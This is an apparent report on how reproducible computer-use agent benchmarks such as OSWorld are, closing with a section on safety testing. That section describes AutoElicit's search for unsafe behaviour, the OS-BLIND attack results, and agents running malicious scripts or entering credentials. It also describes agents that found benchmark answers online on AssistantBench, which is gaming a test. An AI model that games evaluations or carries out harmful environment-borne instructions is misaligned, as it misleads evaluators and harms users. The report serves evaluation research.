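About 15 percent of tasks need only a terminal, where the agent types commands instead of clicking. In another 30 percent, commands and short Python scripts can replace much of the clicking. For example, an agent can write a program to fill the blank cells in a spreadsheet. Epoch AI notes that agents with tools for running code score considerably higher on the leaderboard. Two agents with equal scores may therefore differ a good deal in how well they use a screen and mouse.

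XLANG also kept editing the benchmark, and had changed about 10 percent of the instructions since the July 2025 repair. Epoch AI calls this highly unusual for a benchmark meant to stay fixed. Corrections can make agents seem to improve when they have not. If XLANG repaired 36 impossible tasks and an unchanged agent could then do 60 percent of them, the agent's score would rise by six points. Leaving the errors in place would keep the scores comparable, but they would still be wrong.

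XLANG and Epoch AI disagree about how much the original repair changed. XLANG says it mainly altered checkers and edited instructions only when necessary, while Epoch AI says the July release changed most instructions as well as the checkers. In either case, reported scores should include the exact benchmark version.

XLANG tried to prevent some of these problems in OSWorld 2.0. Its tasks use 31 websites that testers host themselves, including copies of email and banking services, so outside companies cannot redesign or block them. Before the release, the team also looked for cases where the scoring rejected correct work or accepted incorrect work. But some tasks now need an AI model to judge, for example, whether an email suits its context. According to *OSWORLD 2.0*, these judgments make up 11.5 percent of the total score. Another model plays the user and answers the agent's questions.

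Testers have to choose the models that act as judge and simulated user, and scores can vary with that choice. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) names the dated release of OSWorld 2.0 that its team used, but the team chose the models itself, using Alibaba's qwen3.7-plus as agent, judge and simulated user. Another team using a different judge might score the same work differently. XLANG reduces this risk by testing its judging prompts on several models before accepting them.

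### What benchmark papers leave out

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their audit after finding two scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still could not tell which score to cite. The two teams had used different harnesses, and the official harness had changed in the meantime.

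*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scores the papers that introduced twelve well-known benchmarks, along with their code pages. Eight of the benchmarks test agents. The other four are static tests, in which a model answers a fixed set of questions or writes short programs. Each paper could get 0, 0.5 or 1 in each of five categories: the version of the benchmark, the harness, the model's settings, the cost, and a count of each kind of failure. The overall score is the average of the categories that apply.

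The agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 and the static ones 0.66. OSWorld got 0.30, with half marks for the first three categories and zero for cost and failures. Removing the harness category, which doesn't apply to static tests, would lower the agent average slightly, to 0.36, so that category doesn't explain the gap.

None of the eight agent papers gave the cost of running the models. Without it, a reader may not know whether a score came from one attempt or the best of many. None identified a fixed copy of the environment either. Developers often distribute environments as Docker images, which contain an operating system and its programs. They usually refer to an image by a tag such as "latest", which they can later attach to a different image. A digest is calculated from the image's contents, so it changes whenever they do. OSWorld's instructions gave no digest, so someone who followed them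 a year later might have downloaded a different environment.

Similarly, a company can change a closed model without changing its public name, so papers also need to report the date of the test with each score. Several of the papers omitted it.

One auditor did all the scoring in a single pass, and Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge that a second auditor could reasonably change a few of the marks. OSWorld's score is especially uncertain because a web version of its paper failed to load, so the auditor worked from the abstract and the code page. The audit also covers only the papers that introduced the benchmarks. Later papers that report agents' scores may disclose more or less, and a careful experiment can have a poor write-up.

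One remedy is to retest every competing agent under the same conditions. *CUA-Master* (2026), which presents an agent with 27 billion parameters, did this for most of its comparisons, using the same environment settings, actions and scoring rules. Another is to standardise the machines. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures how quickly agents work, gives them all the same virtual machine setup because differences in hardware and software had made earlier timings unreliable.

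### Variation between runs

Even on identical machines, an agent may complete a task in one run and fail it in the next. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had the Agent S3 harness attempt each OSWorld task ten times with GPT-5. It succeeded at least once on about 78 percent of tasks but all ten times on only about 36 percent, so about 42 percent of tasks had mixed results.

They also ran six agents three times each. The table gives each agent's average success rate per run and the share of tasks it completed in all three runs, both in percent.

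| Model | One run | All three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5 with Agent S3 | 57.6 | 45.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with Agent S3 | 32.9 | 22.2 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 25.3 | 15.2 |
| OpenCUA | 22.6 | 12.5 |

The overall score varies less between runs than the results for individual tasks, because unexpected successes and failures partly cancel out. Judging from GPT-5's figures, repeating the whole benchmark would typically move its score by about two points if the runs are independent. A two-point lead in a single run is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better. Single runs are common. According to Yutori, Claude Fable 5's score of 86.0 percent comes from one run. Most of the scores that Zhou, Zhang and colleagues measured on CUA-Lite also come from single runs.

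Scores vary partly because a model normally picks each piece of text with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls how much. OpenAI requires a temperature of 1 for GPT-5, but researchers who run an open-weights model can remove the randomness by setting the temperature to zero. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did this for three such models. The share of tasks completed in all three runs rose from 12.5 to 18.0 percent for OpenCUA and from 15.2 to 20.5 percent for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2 to 16.6 percent for Qwen.

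Even at zero temperature, OpenCUA completed an average of 25.9 percent of tasks per run, but only 18.0 percent of tasks in every run. If every run had been identical, each task would have passed every time or never, and the two figures would have matched. Something other than the model's word choices must have varied, perhaps how long a page or program took to load.

Small changes to the desktop also made at least one model less consistent. The researchers changed the wallpaper, icons, cursor size, time zone and dock position, none of which should matter to the tasks. When two of Claude Sonnet 4.6's three runs used altered desktops, the share of tasks it completed in all three runs fell from 61.2 to 55.7 percent. GPT-5 had a smaller drop that could have been due to chance, and Kimi K2.5's results barely changed.

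Clearer instructions helped all three models. GPT-5 completed 57.6 percent of tasks in all three runs after the researchers had a model rewrite the instructions, up from 45.4 percent. The researchers attribute the improvement to less ambiguity. In one of the original tasks, for example, a user asks for a "note" on a slide, which could mean a comment or the speaker's notes. But the model that rewrote the instructions could see the checkers, so some of the gain came from telling agents about faulty checkers, as in the task with the five addresses.

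### The replay script

Keeping the environment fixed should make scores easier to reproduce because it removes a source of variation. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) give developers a checklist that includes freezing the environment at release and avoiding websites that keep changing. They also examined ten agent benchmarks and found scoring flaws in seven and flawed tasks in seven.

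Frozen environments have their own weakness, because a script can replay a recorded solution without looking at the screen. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, a study from Meta, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) built such a script, about one megabyte in size. For each task, it repeats in order the clicks and keystrokes they recorded from a successful run by a leading model.

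| Benchmark | Model that supplied the recordings | Model's score | Script's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.7% | 6.9% |

The script and its source scored within half a point of each other on OSWorld, effectively a tie, which is remarkable for a program that cannot see the screen. The script did better than its source on MobileWorld, a phone benchmark, but the researchers used only 96 of the 201 tasks because the others needed services they could not access or run reliably. It failed almost completely on DigiWorld, which Meta designed to defeat this kind of copying.

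A measure called pass@k explains how a script can beat the agent it copies. Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent completes at least once in *k* attempts. If an agent has probability *p* of completing a task on each independent attempt, it fails all *k* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. Its chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A benchmark's pass@k is the probability that an agent completes a task at least once in k attempts, averaged over all tasks. For example, on a benchmark of ten tasks, an agent might always complete four, complete each of another three half the time, and never complete the remaining three.

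| Number of tasks | Chance of success per attempt | Expected successes, one attempt | Expected successes, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 50% | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **5.5 (55%)** | **6.9 (69%)** |

The agent has a 50 percent chance of solving each of the three uncertain tasks on any one attempt, so its chance of solving each at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 percent. Its average score on a single attempt is 55 percent, while its pass@5, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, is 69 percent.

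Suppose someone records all five attempts at each task and writes a script that replays a successful attempt for each task that has one. In a deterministic environment, the same actions from the same starting point always have the same result, so every replay succeeds. The script fails only on tasks where all five attempts failed, so its expected score is the agent's pass@5, 69 percent. With enough recordings, it would complete every task that the agent has any chance of completing.

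Pass@k is useful for code generation, where a developer can test several programs separately and keep the one that works. It is less suitable for computer use, because a failed attempt may already have sent an email or deleted a file. D'Oro and colleagues argue that the success rate on a single attempt is what matters to a user.

The replay result shows that a high score on a fixed benchmark can't by itself prove that an agent understands the screen. It doesn't show that Claude Opus 4.6 memorised OSWorld, since the researchers deliberately gave the script its recordings. However, a model could gain some of the same advantage by training on recordings of the test tasks. XLANG publishes trajectories from the agents it tests. Outsiders need them to find scoring errors, but anyone could also use them to build a replay script or train a model.

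OSWorld is not perfectly deterministic, so the script's score only approximately equals pass@k there. The study describes OSWorld as working without live internet access, but Epoch AI found that some of its tasks rely on it. Those tasks are harder to replay and reproduce because the websites change.

### Repeatable tests with varied tasks

DigiWorld is designed to make tests repeatable without making them predictable. It has 15 Android apps that run without any outside service, and 387 kinds of task, such as sending money to someone. The amount, the recipient, the account's existing data, the app's appearance and the starting screen can all change, giving more than 3.2 million combinations. A tester can restore any combination exactly, but an agent that has memorised where to tap will usually tap the wrong thing.

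Automatic generation could produce many broken tasks, so software checks each combination before anyone tests an agent. For instance, it confirms that the account has enough money for the payment and that the payment isn't already recorded. The checker then reads the app's database instead of relying on a screenshot.

Even for a strong agent such as Claude Opus 4.6, changing only an app's colours and layout moved the success rate on a task by about 16 percentage points on average, though some of that was ordinary variation between runs. A benchmark with one fixed appearance would measure only one of those success rates.

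This variety requires more runs and more complicated statistics. A second team that draws different combinations can't expect to match the first team's passes and failures one by one, so both teams need to report how uncertain their averages are. The usual formula for a 95 percent confidence interval is meant to give a range that contains the true success rate 95 percent of the time. D'Oro and colleagues found that with three attempts, it did so only 25 percent of the time. For example, if all three attempts succeed, the formula gives a range of zero width at 100 percent. D'Oro and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which stays wide when there are few attempts, and a method for the overall score that also accounts for differences between tasks and configurations.

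With these methods, the ranges for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlapped, and the researchers did not consider the difference between the two models meaningful. By their count, a practical evaluation takes 7,740 runs per model, compared with 361 for a single pass through OSWorld.

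## How much does an open release improve reproducibility?

When a developer publishes an agent, other people can repeat its tests for as long as they keep the files. They can also investigate disagreements between scores, which are common. In October 2026, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues reported scores of both 35.6 percent and 42.8 percent for the open model EvoCUA-8B on the same 332 OSWorld tasks. How much an outsider can redo depends on which parts the developer published.

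| Published part | What an outsider can do with it | What can still prevent an exact repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the same model at any time, on old tests or new ones | Unknown harness settings, too little hardware |
| Harness | Repeat the way the agent observes and acts | A closed model that changes or disappears |
| Environment and checkers | Run other agents on the same tasks | Live websites, judge models that no longer exist |
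| Trajectories | Score old runs again and look for errors or cheating | They record past runs and can't produce new ones |
| Training data and code | Train the agent again and test why it works | Missing data, chance differences between training runs |

### Stored weights and hosted models

A stored copy of a model's weights doesn't change, so researchers can test it years later on benchmarks that its developer never saw. XLANG's maintainers tested UI-TARS-1.5-7B in July 2025. More than a year later, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues ran the same model on the much harder OSWorld 2.1, where it scored 0.5 percent. Meituan's *EvoCUA* (2026) classes the model's successor, UI-TARS-2, as closed-weights, so outsiders need ByteDance's cooperation to repeat its score.

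Tests of open agents can also depend on closed models. WebArena, a benchmark of 812 browser tasks, sometimes uses a language model to judge whether an agent's answer means the same as the expected one. CUA-Lite runs WebArena through the BrowserGym package, whose code specifies OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. OpenAI had retired that model, so Zhou, Zhang and colleagues replaced it with GPT-4.1. As a result, someone who has kept an agent's weights and a full copy of WebArena still can't repeat an old score exactly, and no one can now run the two judges side by side to measure how much the change matters. The same problem could recur with GPT-4.1, which is also closed, but a judge with public weights would avoid it.

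Providers sometimes change a model without changing its name. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports that when DeepSeek updated its R1 model, the hosting company Together AI began serving the new version under the old name the same day. Tests run under that name before and after the update therefore cover two different models. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other hosts, could by default send one request to a copy of a model with weights rounded to 4 bits and the next to a copy with weights rounded to 8 bits. The coarser rounding can change a model's answers.

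DeepSeek published R1's weights, so a researcher could avoid both problems by running a private copy. Open weights don't protect people who rent the model from a host. Most people who test the largest open agents rent them, because these agents need more hardware than most laboratories have.

### CUA-Lite's harnesses and reference scores

CUA-Lite is the broadest attempt so far to run open and closed computer-use agents with the same published code. All its environments use one observation format and one set of actions for each kind of device. Each model's harness translates between that format and the one the model learned in training, for instance by converting click positions to a shared scale from 0 to 1,000. The harness also controls how much history the model receives. The open models keep between one and five recent screenshots, while the closed models keep all of them.

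Zhou, Zhang and colleagues tested 15 models, 11 with open weights and four closed, on 12 benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks test finding things on a screen, three test desktop use, three test browser use and four test phone use. The table shows scores in percent on six of the 12 benchmarks for two of the best open models and two closed ones.

| Benchmark | UI-Venus-2-9B (open) | Qwen3.8-27B (open) | GPT-6 Astra (closed) | Claude Opus 5 (closed) |
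|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro (finding things on screen) | 71.9 | 75.4 | 93.9 | 85.3 |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 50.5 | 59.2 | 75.1 | 78.7 |
| WebArena (browser) | 30.7 | 24.5 | 53.3 | 51.7 |
| MiniWoB++ (browser) | 59.2 | 64.8 | 87.2 | 91.2 |
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 62.1 | 64.7 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
| MobileWorld (phone) | 59.0 | 32.5 | 85.5 | 78.6 |

Most earlier scores came without a runnable evaluation script, but the researchers publish the command used to produce each of these reference scores. Outsiders can use those commands to rerun the open models indefinitely, and the closed models until OpenAI or Anthropic changes or withdraws them.

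These figures may not be comparable with scores published elsewhere under the same benchmark names. The WebArena score covers 241 of the 812 tasks, one from each group of similar tasks. The MobileWorld score covers 117 of 201, because the rest need extra tools or a simulated user. A third browser test, WebVoyager, runs on offline copies of 15 websites, so it is easier to repeat but no longer measures how agents cope with the live sites.

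### The rebuilt OSWorld machine

OSWorld's virtual machine came without build instructions, so outsiders could run it but could not easily change or check its contents. It also needs KVM, a Linux feature for running virtual machines at close to full speed, and many shared and cloud computers don't offer it.

The CUA-Lite team wrote build files that recreate the desktop as a container, which shares the host computer's operating system and doesn't need a complete one of its own, as a virtual machine does. The container takes up 6.8 gigabytes of disk space and 0.6 gigabytes of memory, compared with 31 and 3.8 for the virtual machine, and starts in 21 seconds instead of 29. Outsiders can therefore run several times as many copies on the same computer, which makes repeated tests cheaper.

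A cheaper machine is useful only if agents score similarly on it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models on 332 of the tasks in both versions, leaving out 29 that are impossible by design and eight that need a Google account. Scores differed by 2.7 points on average, and the rank correlation was 0.98, where 1 means the models rank in the same order on both versions.

The differences were partly systematic, though. All nine models that scored above 25 percent on the virtual machine did worse in the container, while three of the four weakest did better. GPT-5.5, for example, fell from 72.3 to 67.9 percent. The container is probably slightly harder for capable agents, so scores from the two versions shouldn't be ranked together.

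The same nine models also appear in the reference run, which used the original virtual machine and the same 332 tasks. Their scores differed by an average of 3.3 points between the two runs on that machine and 2.5 points between the machine and the container. Rebuilding the computer as a container thus changed the scores less than repeating the run on the original machine.

Open weights didn't make the scores steadier either. GPT-5.5, the only closed model among the nine, scored 71.1 percent in one run and 72.3 in the other. Seven of the eight open models changed by more than those 1.2 points. Over a few weeks or months, a closed model can be as repeatable as an open one if its developer doesn't change it.

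### UI-TARS and EvoCUA compared

Two of the open models also have verified scores on XLANG's leaderboard. One of them seems to reproduce almost perfectly and the other badly.

| | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | EvoCUA-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Verified leaderboard score | 27.4% | 46.1% |
| Date of verified score | July 2025 | January 2026 |
| Number of runs | 2 | 1 |
| Step budget | 100 | 50 |
| CUA-Lite reference run | 27.5% | 35.6% |
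| CUA-Lite comparison run, virtual machine | 29.4% | 42.8% |
| CUA-Lite comparison run, container | 27.7% | 37.8% |

The tests behind these numbers differed in several ways:

- **Tasks.** CUA-Lite used 332 tasks. Leaderboard runs normally cover 361, including the 29 impossible ones, where the agent should report that it can't do what the user asked.
- **Steps.** The leaderboard gives the step budgets in the table. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues used "each benchmark's own step budget" but don't give the number for OSWorld.
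- **Reasoning.** They ran both models with reasoning switched off. Yutori's copy of the leaderboard has no column for this setting.
- **Randomness.** In the reference run, the models always chose the likeliest next piece of text. The leaderboard doesn't list the temperature.
- **Benchmark version.** XLANG kept editing OSWorld's tasks after July 2025, and some of the websites that the tasks use may have changed.

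The 29 impossible tasks missing from the CUA-Lite runs could alone explain the gap between EvoCUA-8B's better CUA-Lite score and its leaderboard score. The CUA-Lite score of 42.8 percent on 332 tasks is about 142 successes, and the leaderboard score of 46.1 percent on 361 tasks is about 166. The two results would match if EvoCUA-8B correctly reported 24 of the missing tasks as impossible. The missing tasks can't fully explain the reference run's lower score. Its 35.6 percent is about 118 successes, and adding all 29 tasks as successes would raise the score to only 41 percent.

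So something else must account for part of the difference. The two CUA-Lite runs used the same tasks on the same kind of virtual machine, yet EvoCUA-8B completed about 24 more tasks in one run than in the other. Chance usually moves an OSWorld score by only about two points, although one large change is less surprising when nine models were tested than when only one was. The researchers describe the two runs as separate and don't say whether they changed any settings between them.

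The verified score of 46.1 percent may still be correct, but it comes from one run that no one has repeated under the same conditions. Because Meituan published the weights and code, anyone with suitable hardware could repeat the run. They would need to run the 361 tasks several times with a budget of 50 steps, then change one setting at a time.

The close match for UI-TARS-1.5-7B is partly luck. Its two leaderboard runs had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so a difference of 0.1 means little, especially since the tasks weren't the same. However, other teams have found similar scores. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues measured an average of 25.3 percent over three runs, and *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report* (Jung, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives 26.3 percent as the model's starting score. All four groups' figures lie between 25 and 30 percent, which is good evidence that the model's ability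 on these tasks is in that range. So many groups could test exactly the same model only because its weights are public.

### Verified scores for closed models

The OSWorld-Verified leaderboard accepts closed models if entrants disclose their agent's code. Entrants arrange a meeting with the maintainers, who run the agent on their own machines. They must also supply a public report explaining how the agent works.

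XLANG Lab also offers a second route, in which a "trusted institution" sends in its monitoring data and trajectories. The maintainers can then check these records without repeating the runs. The leaderboard's columns don't show which entrants took this route, so readers can't tell from the table how closely the maintainers checked a particular score.

Verification makes it harder for a developer to exaggerate its score, and the published code lets others study the harness. But others may not be able to repeat the score a year later, because the private model may have changed. The score also depends on who wrote the harness. For the first verified results, XLANG Lab based its code for OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude models on an earlier project and the companies' published examples, then adjusted it in trial runs. Either company might have got a different score with its own harness.

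The earlier project, *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), was a website where people gave the same task to two anonymous agents and voted for the better one. The researchers, many of whom also worked on OpenCUA, collected 2,201 usable votes on 12 agents. They ran the open agents with the published code, weights, and default prompts and settings. For each trial, the system stores the identity of the virtual machine's disk image, hashes of its software packages, and the setup instructions. A second team can use this record to confirm that it has the same machine, but the record can't preserve a live website that a user asked the agents to visit.

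### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

An open harness can make tests of closed models much easier to compare. Kapoor and colleagues built one for their Holistic Agent Leaderboard and used it to test nine models on nine benchmarks. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or just under two dollars each. The benchmarks cover web browsing, programming, scientific research and customer service, but not desktop work, so the results are only indirect evidence about computer-use agents.

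To use the harness, a researcher writes a small function that accepts a task and returns the agent's answer. The harness then runs the agent, scores the answer, and records every call to the model along with its cost. It can use hundreds of virtual machines at once, cutting an evaluation from weeks to hours. Before the harness, setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week. Earlier results were also hard to compare, because only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of these models from a single harness.

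The results show why the harness has to be public. Harnesses written for a particular benchmark did better than a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce research papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, Claude models did better with one harness and OpenAI's models with another. A ranking of models could change with the choice of harness, even when every test is fair and accurate.

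Cost varied far more than accuracy. On the same browsing test, GPT-5 with the SeeAct harness cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use harness cost $1,577, but their scores differed by two percentage points. Kapoor and colleagues use this example to show the effect of harnesses, but the models and their prices also differed, so the harness can't explain the whole difference in cost. Giving a model more reasoning left its accuracy unchanged or made it worse in 21 of 36 comparisons.

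The team published the logs of all their runs, about 2.5 billion tokens. They used Docent, an AI tool, to search logs for suspicious behaviour and checked a sample of its findings by hand. On AssistantBench, which asks agents to research questions on the web, they found eight cases that would have counted as successes by score alone, but in which the agent had located the benchmark's answers online.

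The logs also revealed a serious error in TAU-bench, a customer service benchmark. Its official code included a harness that showed the model a few worked examples before each task, and some of those examples came from the test itself. The team had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this harness and had to discard the results. The faulty file had been public all along, so people could have found the error earlier, but publishing the code didn't ensure that anyone looked.

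Even with an open harness, the team couldn't fully control its tests of hosted models. OpenAI removed a setting from o3 and o4-mini that many harnesses relied on, and those harnesses stopped working until someone rewrote them. Companies also limit how many requests a customer can send. If a harness mishandles a refused request, the benchmark records a wrong answer even though the model never received the question.

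Cost also limited the testing. Anthropic's standard spending cap was $5,000 a month, even for customers in its highest tier, and larger tests needed special approval. The researchers left Claude Opus 4.1 out of the browsing test because they expected it to cost about $20,000. They ran most of the other combinations only once, so many of the smaller differences they found could be due to chance. Open weights would remove the spending cap and the refused requests, but researchers would have to pay for the hardware.

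### Retraining from released data

No outside group appears to have retrained OpenCUA from its published data and matched its score. In the closest attempt, Jung and colleagues at NVIDIA and the University of Washington further trained ByteDance's UI-TARS-1.5-7B on AgentNet, OpenCUA's public dataset. After one pass through the data, the model's OSWorld score had fallen from 26.3 percent to between 8 and 10 percent.

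They also trained the same model on ProCUA-SFT, their own collection of 93,000 recordings. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 produced the recordings by generating tasks for a live desktop, checking that they were possible, and carrying them out. This training raised the score to 45.0 percent.

The amount of training could explain part of this difference, but not the low AgentNet score. The ProCUA run lasted about 4,800 steps and the AgentNet run 750, but a model trained on ProCUA recordings for only about 700 steps still reached 27.3 percent. Jung and colleagues blame too little variety in AgentNet's tasks, too few tasks that span several applications, and mistakes by the people who made the recordings.

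The comparison also favoured the NVIDIA team's own data. Many of the ProCUA recordings begin from OSWorld's example desktops, and nearly half of the recordings with an application label use LibreOffice, which features heavily in OSWorld. XLANG Lab had deliberately kept OSWorld's tasks out of AgentNet, and it reports that more than half of AgentNet's tasks come from Windows, while OSWorld runs on Ubuntu. The ProCUA recordings also presented past screenshots in the same layout that the model would see during the test. The NVIDIA team had a new dataset to promote, but it published the data, so others have a chance to check the result.

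The experiment shows that the public recordings don't reliably improve an agent on their own, but it doesn't show that XLANG's account of OpenCUA is wrong. XLANG started from Qwen2.5-VL, a general model, while the NVIDIA team started from an agent that already had its own behavior and action format. *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (2026) explains that XLANG also trained on AgentNet together with two older collections, ShowUI and UGround, and general training data from Moonshot's Kimi team. Someone who wants to repeat OpenCUA's result needs the rest of that data and the training settings too.

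The public recordings are in fairly good condition. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues converted 22,336 of the 22,625 released recordings, about 99 percent, into CUA-Lite's format, dropping any with a missing screenshot or a click outside the screen. They used other recordings for their own training experiment, so it didn't involve retraining OpenCUA. Jung and colleagues found that XLANG's release doesn't label the Windows and macOS recordings, about 18,000 in all, by application. Outsiders therefore can't easily test whether a particular kind of software is responsible for a gain or a loss.

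Neither team gives the cost of its training in money or computing hours, but the NVIDIA team's settings allow a rough estimate. Each of the 750 AgentNet steps used 512 sequences of up to 32,000 tokens, or at most 12.3 billion tokens in all. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per token for each of the model's parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the total is

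6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (12.3 × 10⁹) ≈ 5 × 10²⁰ operations.

An A100 graphics processor working at 40 percent of its maximum speed performs about 125 trillion operations per second, so the job would take roughly 1,150 processor-hours. That is about six days on a machine with eight A100s, like the one the CUA-Lite team used, or about $2,300 at an assumed price of two dollars per processor-hour. The actual time and cost were probably lower, because many sequences would have been shorter than the limit.

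Retraining OpenCUA-7B faithfully would cost more, because XLANG used nearly twice as many recordings as it released, along with the other data. The 72-billion-parameter model would need about ten times as much computing for each token. A university laboratory could probably still afford to retrain the smallest version, but the missing training code and recordings are a larger obstacle than the cost.

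## Do open releases lead to more safety testing, and what does it find?

Publishing an agent's weights can lead to safety tests that would not otherwise happen. *RedTeamCUA* (2025), a test of attacks on computer-use agents, left out OpenCUA because the researchers could not get access to it. By April 2026, the weights were public and two other teams had tested its 7-, 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions. In one of those tests, none of the open agents refused a harmful task. However, outsiders also test closed agents through paid access. A low harm score also sometimes means only that an agent is not capable enough to do damage.

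### Three kinds of access

| Access | What a tester can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Paid interface | Give the agent tasks and attacks, and record its actions | The model's internals, and often its full reasoning |
| Downloaded weights | Run a fixed copy, read and change its internals, rewrite its reasoning | Safeguards that a company adds on its own servers |
| Agreement with the developer | Whatever the developer allows, such as switching some safeguards off | Anything the developer withholds |

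*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that paid access is enough for a thorough search for bad behaviour. The researchers' software, AutoElicit, makes a small change to a harmless instruction and gives the agent the result. If nothing goes wrong, it uses a record of the run to revise the wording and tries again, up to ten times. The main difficulty was that OpenAI's Operator doesn't show its reasoning, so the researchers needed a stronger model to work out from Operator's actions alone whether it had set out to do something unsafe.

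For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government standards agency NIST, downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran the model on cloud machines under its own control. Staff then checked their setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. They warn that the same tests, especially security tests, might give different results on Z.ai's paid service.

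The third kind of access lets a tester run a closed model in a form the public can't buy. For its capability tests, CAISI ran Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 without their system-level safeguards, which are protections around the model, such as a separate program that blocks dangerous requests. CAISI did not remove the refusals each model had learned in training. Other researchers can't repeat those tests unless the companies give them the same access.

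### Safety disclosures in the AI Agent Index

Developers also test their own agents, but most publish little about it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. It found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Of the index's 240 entries on safety, 135 were empty.

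The Index counts seven agents as having an open harness: Alibaba's MobileAgent, Browser Use, ByteDance's Agent TARS, Google's Gemini CLI, n8n's agents, OpenAI's Codex and WRITER. The other 23 are fully closed. Sorting the agents that Staufer and colleagues name under each finding gives this comparison:

| Finding | Open harness (7 agents) | Fully closed (23 agents) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety report on the agent itself | 1 | 3 |
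| Documented outside testing | 1 | 2 |
| No documented way to stop the agent | 2 | 2 |
| Known security incidents or concerns | 0 | 8 |

Developers disclose safety work at about the same rate for both groups, although seven agents are too few for a firm comparison. Both of the open group's positive entries are for OpenAI's Codex. Company size seems to matter more than whether the company publishes its harness. Anthropic's Claude Code, which the Index counts as closed, was the only agent with information in all eight safety categories. Moonshot AI, which publishes the weights of its Kimi models, tied for last with information in one.

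The open group's lack of known incidents is weak evidence of safety, because attackers and researchers may have paid more attention to popular closed products. For example, security researchers found several ways to hijack Perplexity's closed Comet browser in 2025. The Index also leaves out research agents such as OpenCUA because it covers finished products, most of which run on closed GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Staufer and colleagues collected documents and didn't test the agents, so tests by outsiders are a better source on how open agents behave.

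### OS-BLIND

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, April 2026) introduced OS-BLIND, the largest direct comparison of open and closed computer-use agents. It has 300 tasks on OSWorld's Ubuntu desktop. Every instruction sounds harmless, and the danger appears only when the agent starts work.

In 159 of the tasks, the threat comes from the environment, such as a fake login page, a misleading pop-up, a gambling site or illegal content. In the other 141, the agent causes harm by doing what the user asked, such as forwarding a document that contains passwords, running a malicious script or sending someone an abusive message. Two experts wrote the tasks by hand, and the project took more than 1,000 hours of expert work.

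An attack counts as successful only if the agent does something harmful, such as entering a password on a fake login page. Just opening the page doesn't count. GPT-4o judged most runs against written descriptions of the harm, and its verdicts agreed closely with those of human experts. Each agent attempted every task three times, and the attack counted as successful if at least one run was harmful. The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

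| Agent | Weights | Threat in the environment | Harm caused by the agent | All 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B | Open | 96.2 | 91.5 | 94.0 |
| EvoCUA-32B | Open | 98.7 | 96.5 | 97.7 |
| OpenCUA-7B | Open | 99.4 | 97.2 | 98.3 |
| OpenCUA-32B | Open | 99.4 | 98.6 | 99.0 |
| OpenCUA-72B | Open | 100.0 | 95.0 | 97.7 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Open | 99.4 | 90.1 | 95.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 82.4 | 62.4 | 73.0 |
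| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 54.7 | 40.4 | 48.0 |

None of the open agents explicitly refused any task. The Claude models refused some, nearly always at the first step, and rarely reconsidered once they had started work. In one case, Opus 4.5 identified a website as a betting and gambling site, then wrote the trading guide the user had asked for. In the tasks with malicious code inside a software project, both Claude models followed the project's instructions and ran the set-up scripts without reading them.

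Counting the worst of three runs makes every agent look worse than a single run would. Opus 4.5 caused harm at least once on 144 tasks, but in all three runs on only 89, or 30 percent of all tasks. Ding and colleagues also allowed the open agents 20 steps per task and the Claude models 15, because Claude costs more to run. The extra steps gave the open agents more time to do harm, but they can't explain why those agents never refused.

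The choice of models is a more serious limitation. The six open agents are all specialists trained to complete computer tasks, and both closed models come from Anthropic. The results show that Anthropic's safety training made a difference, but not how much of the gap comes from keeping weights private, since a developer could give an open model similar training before releasing it.

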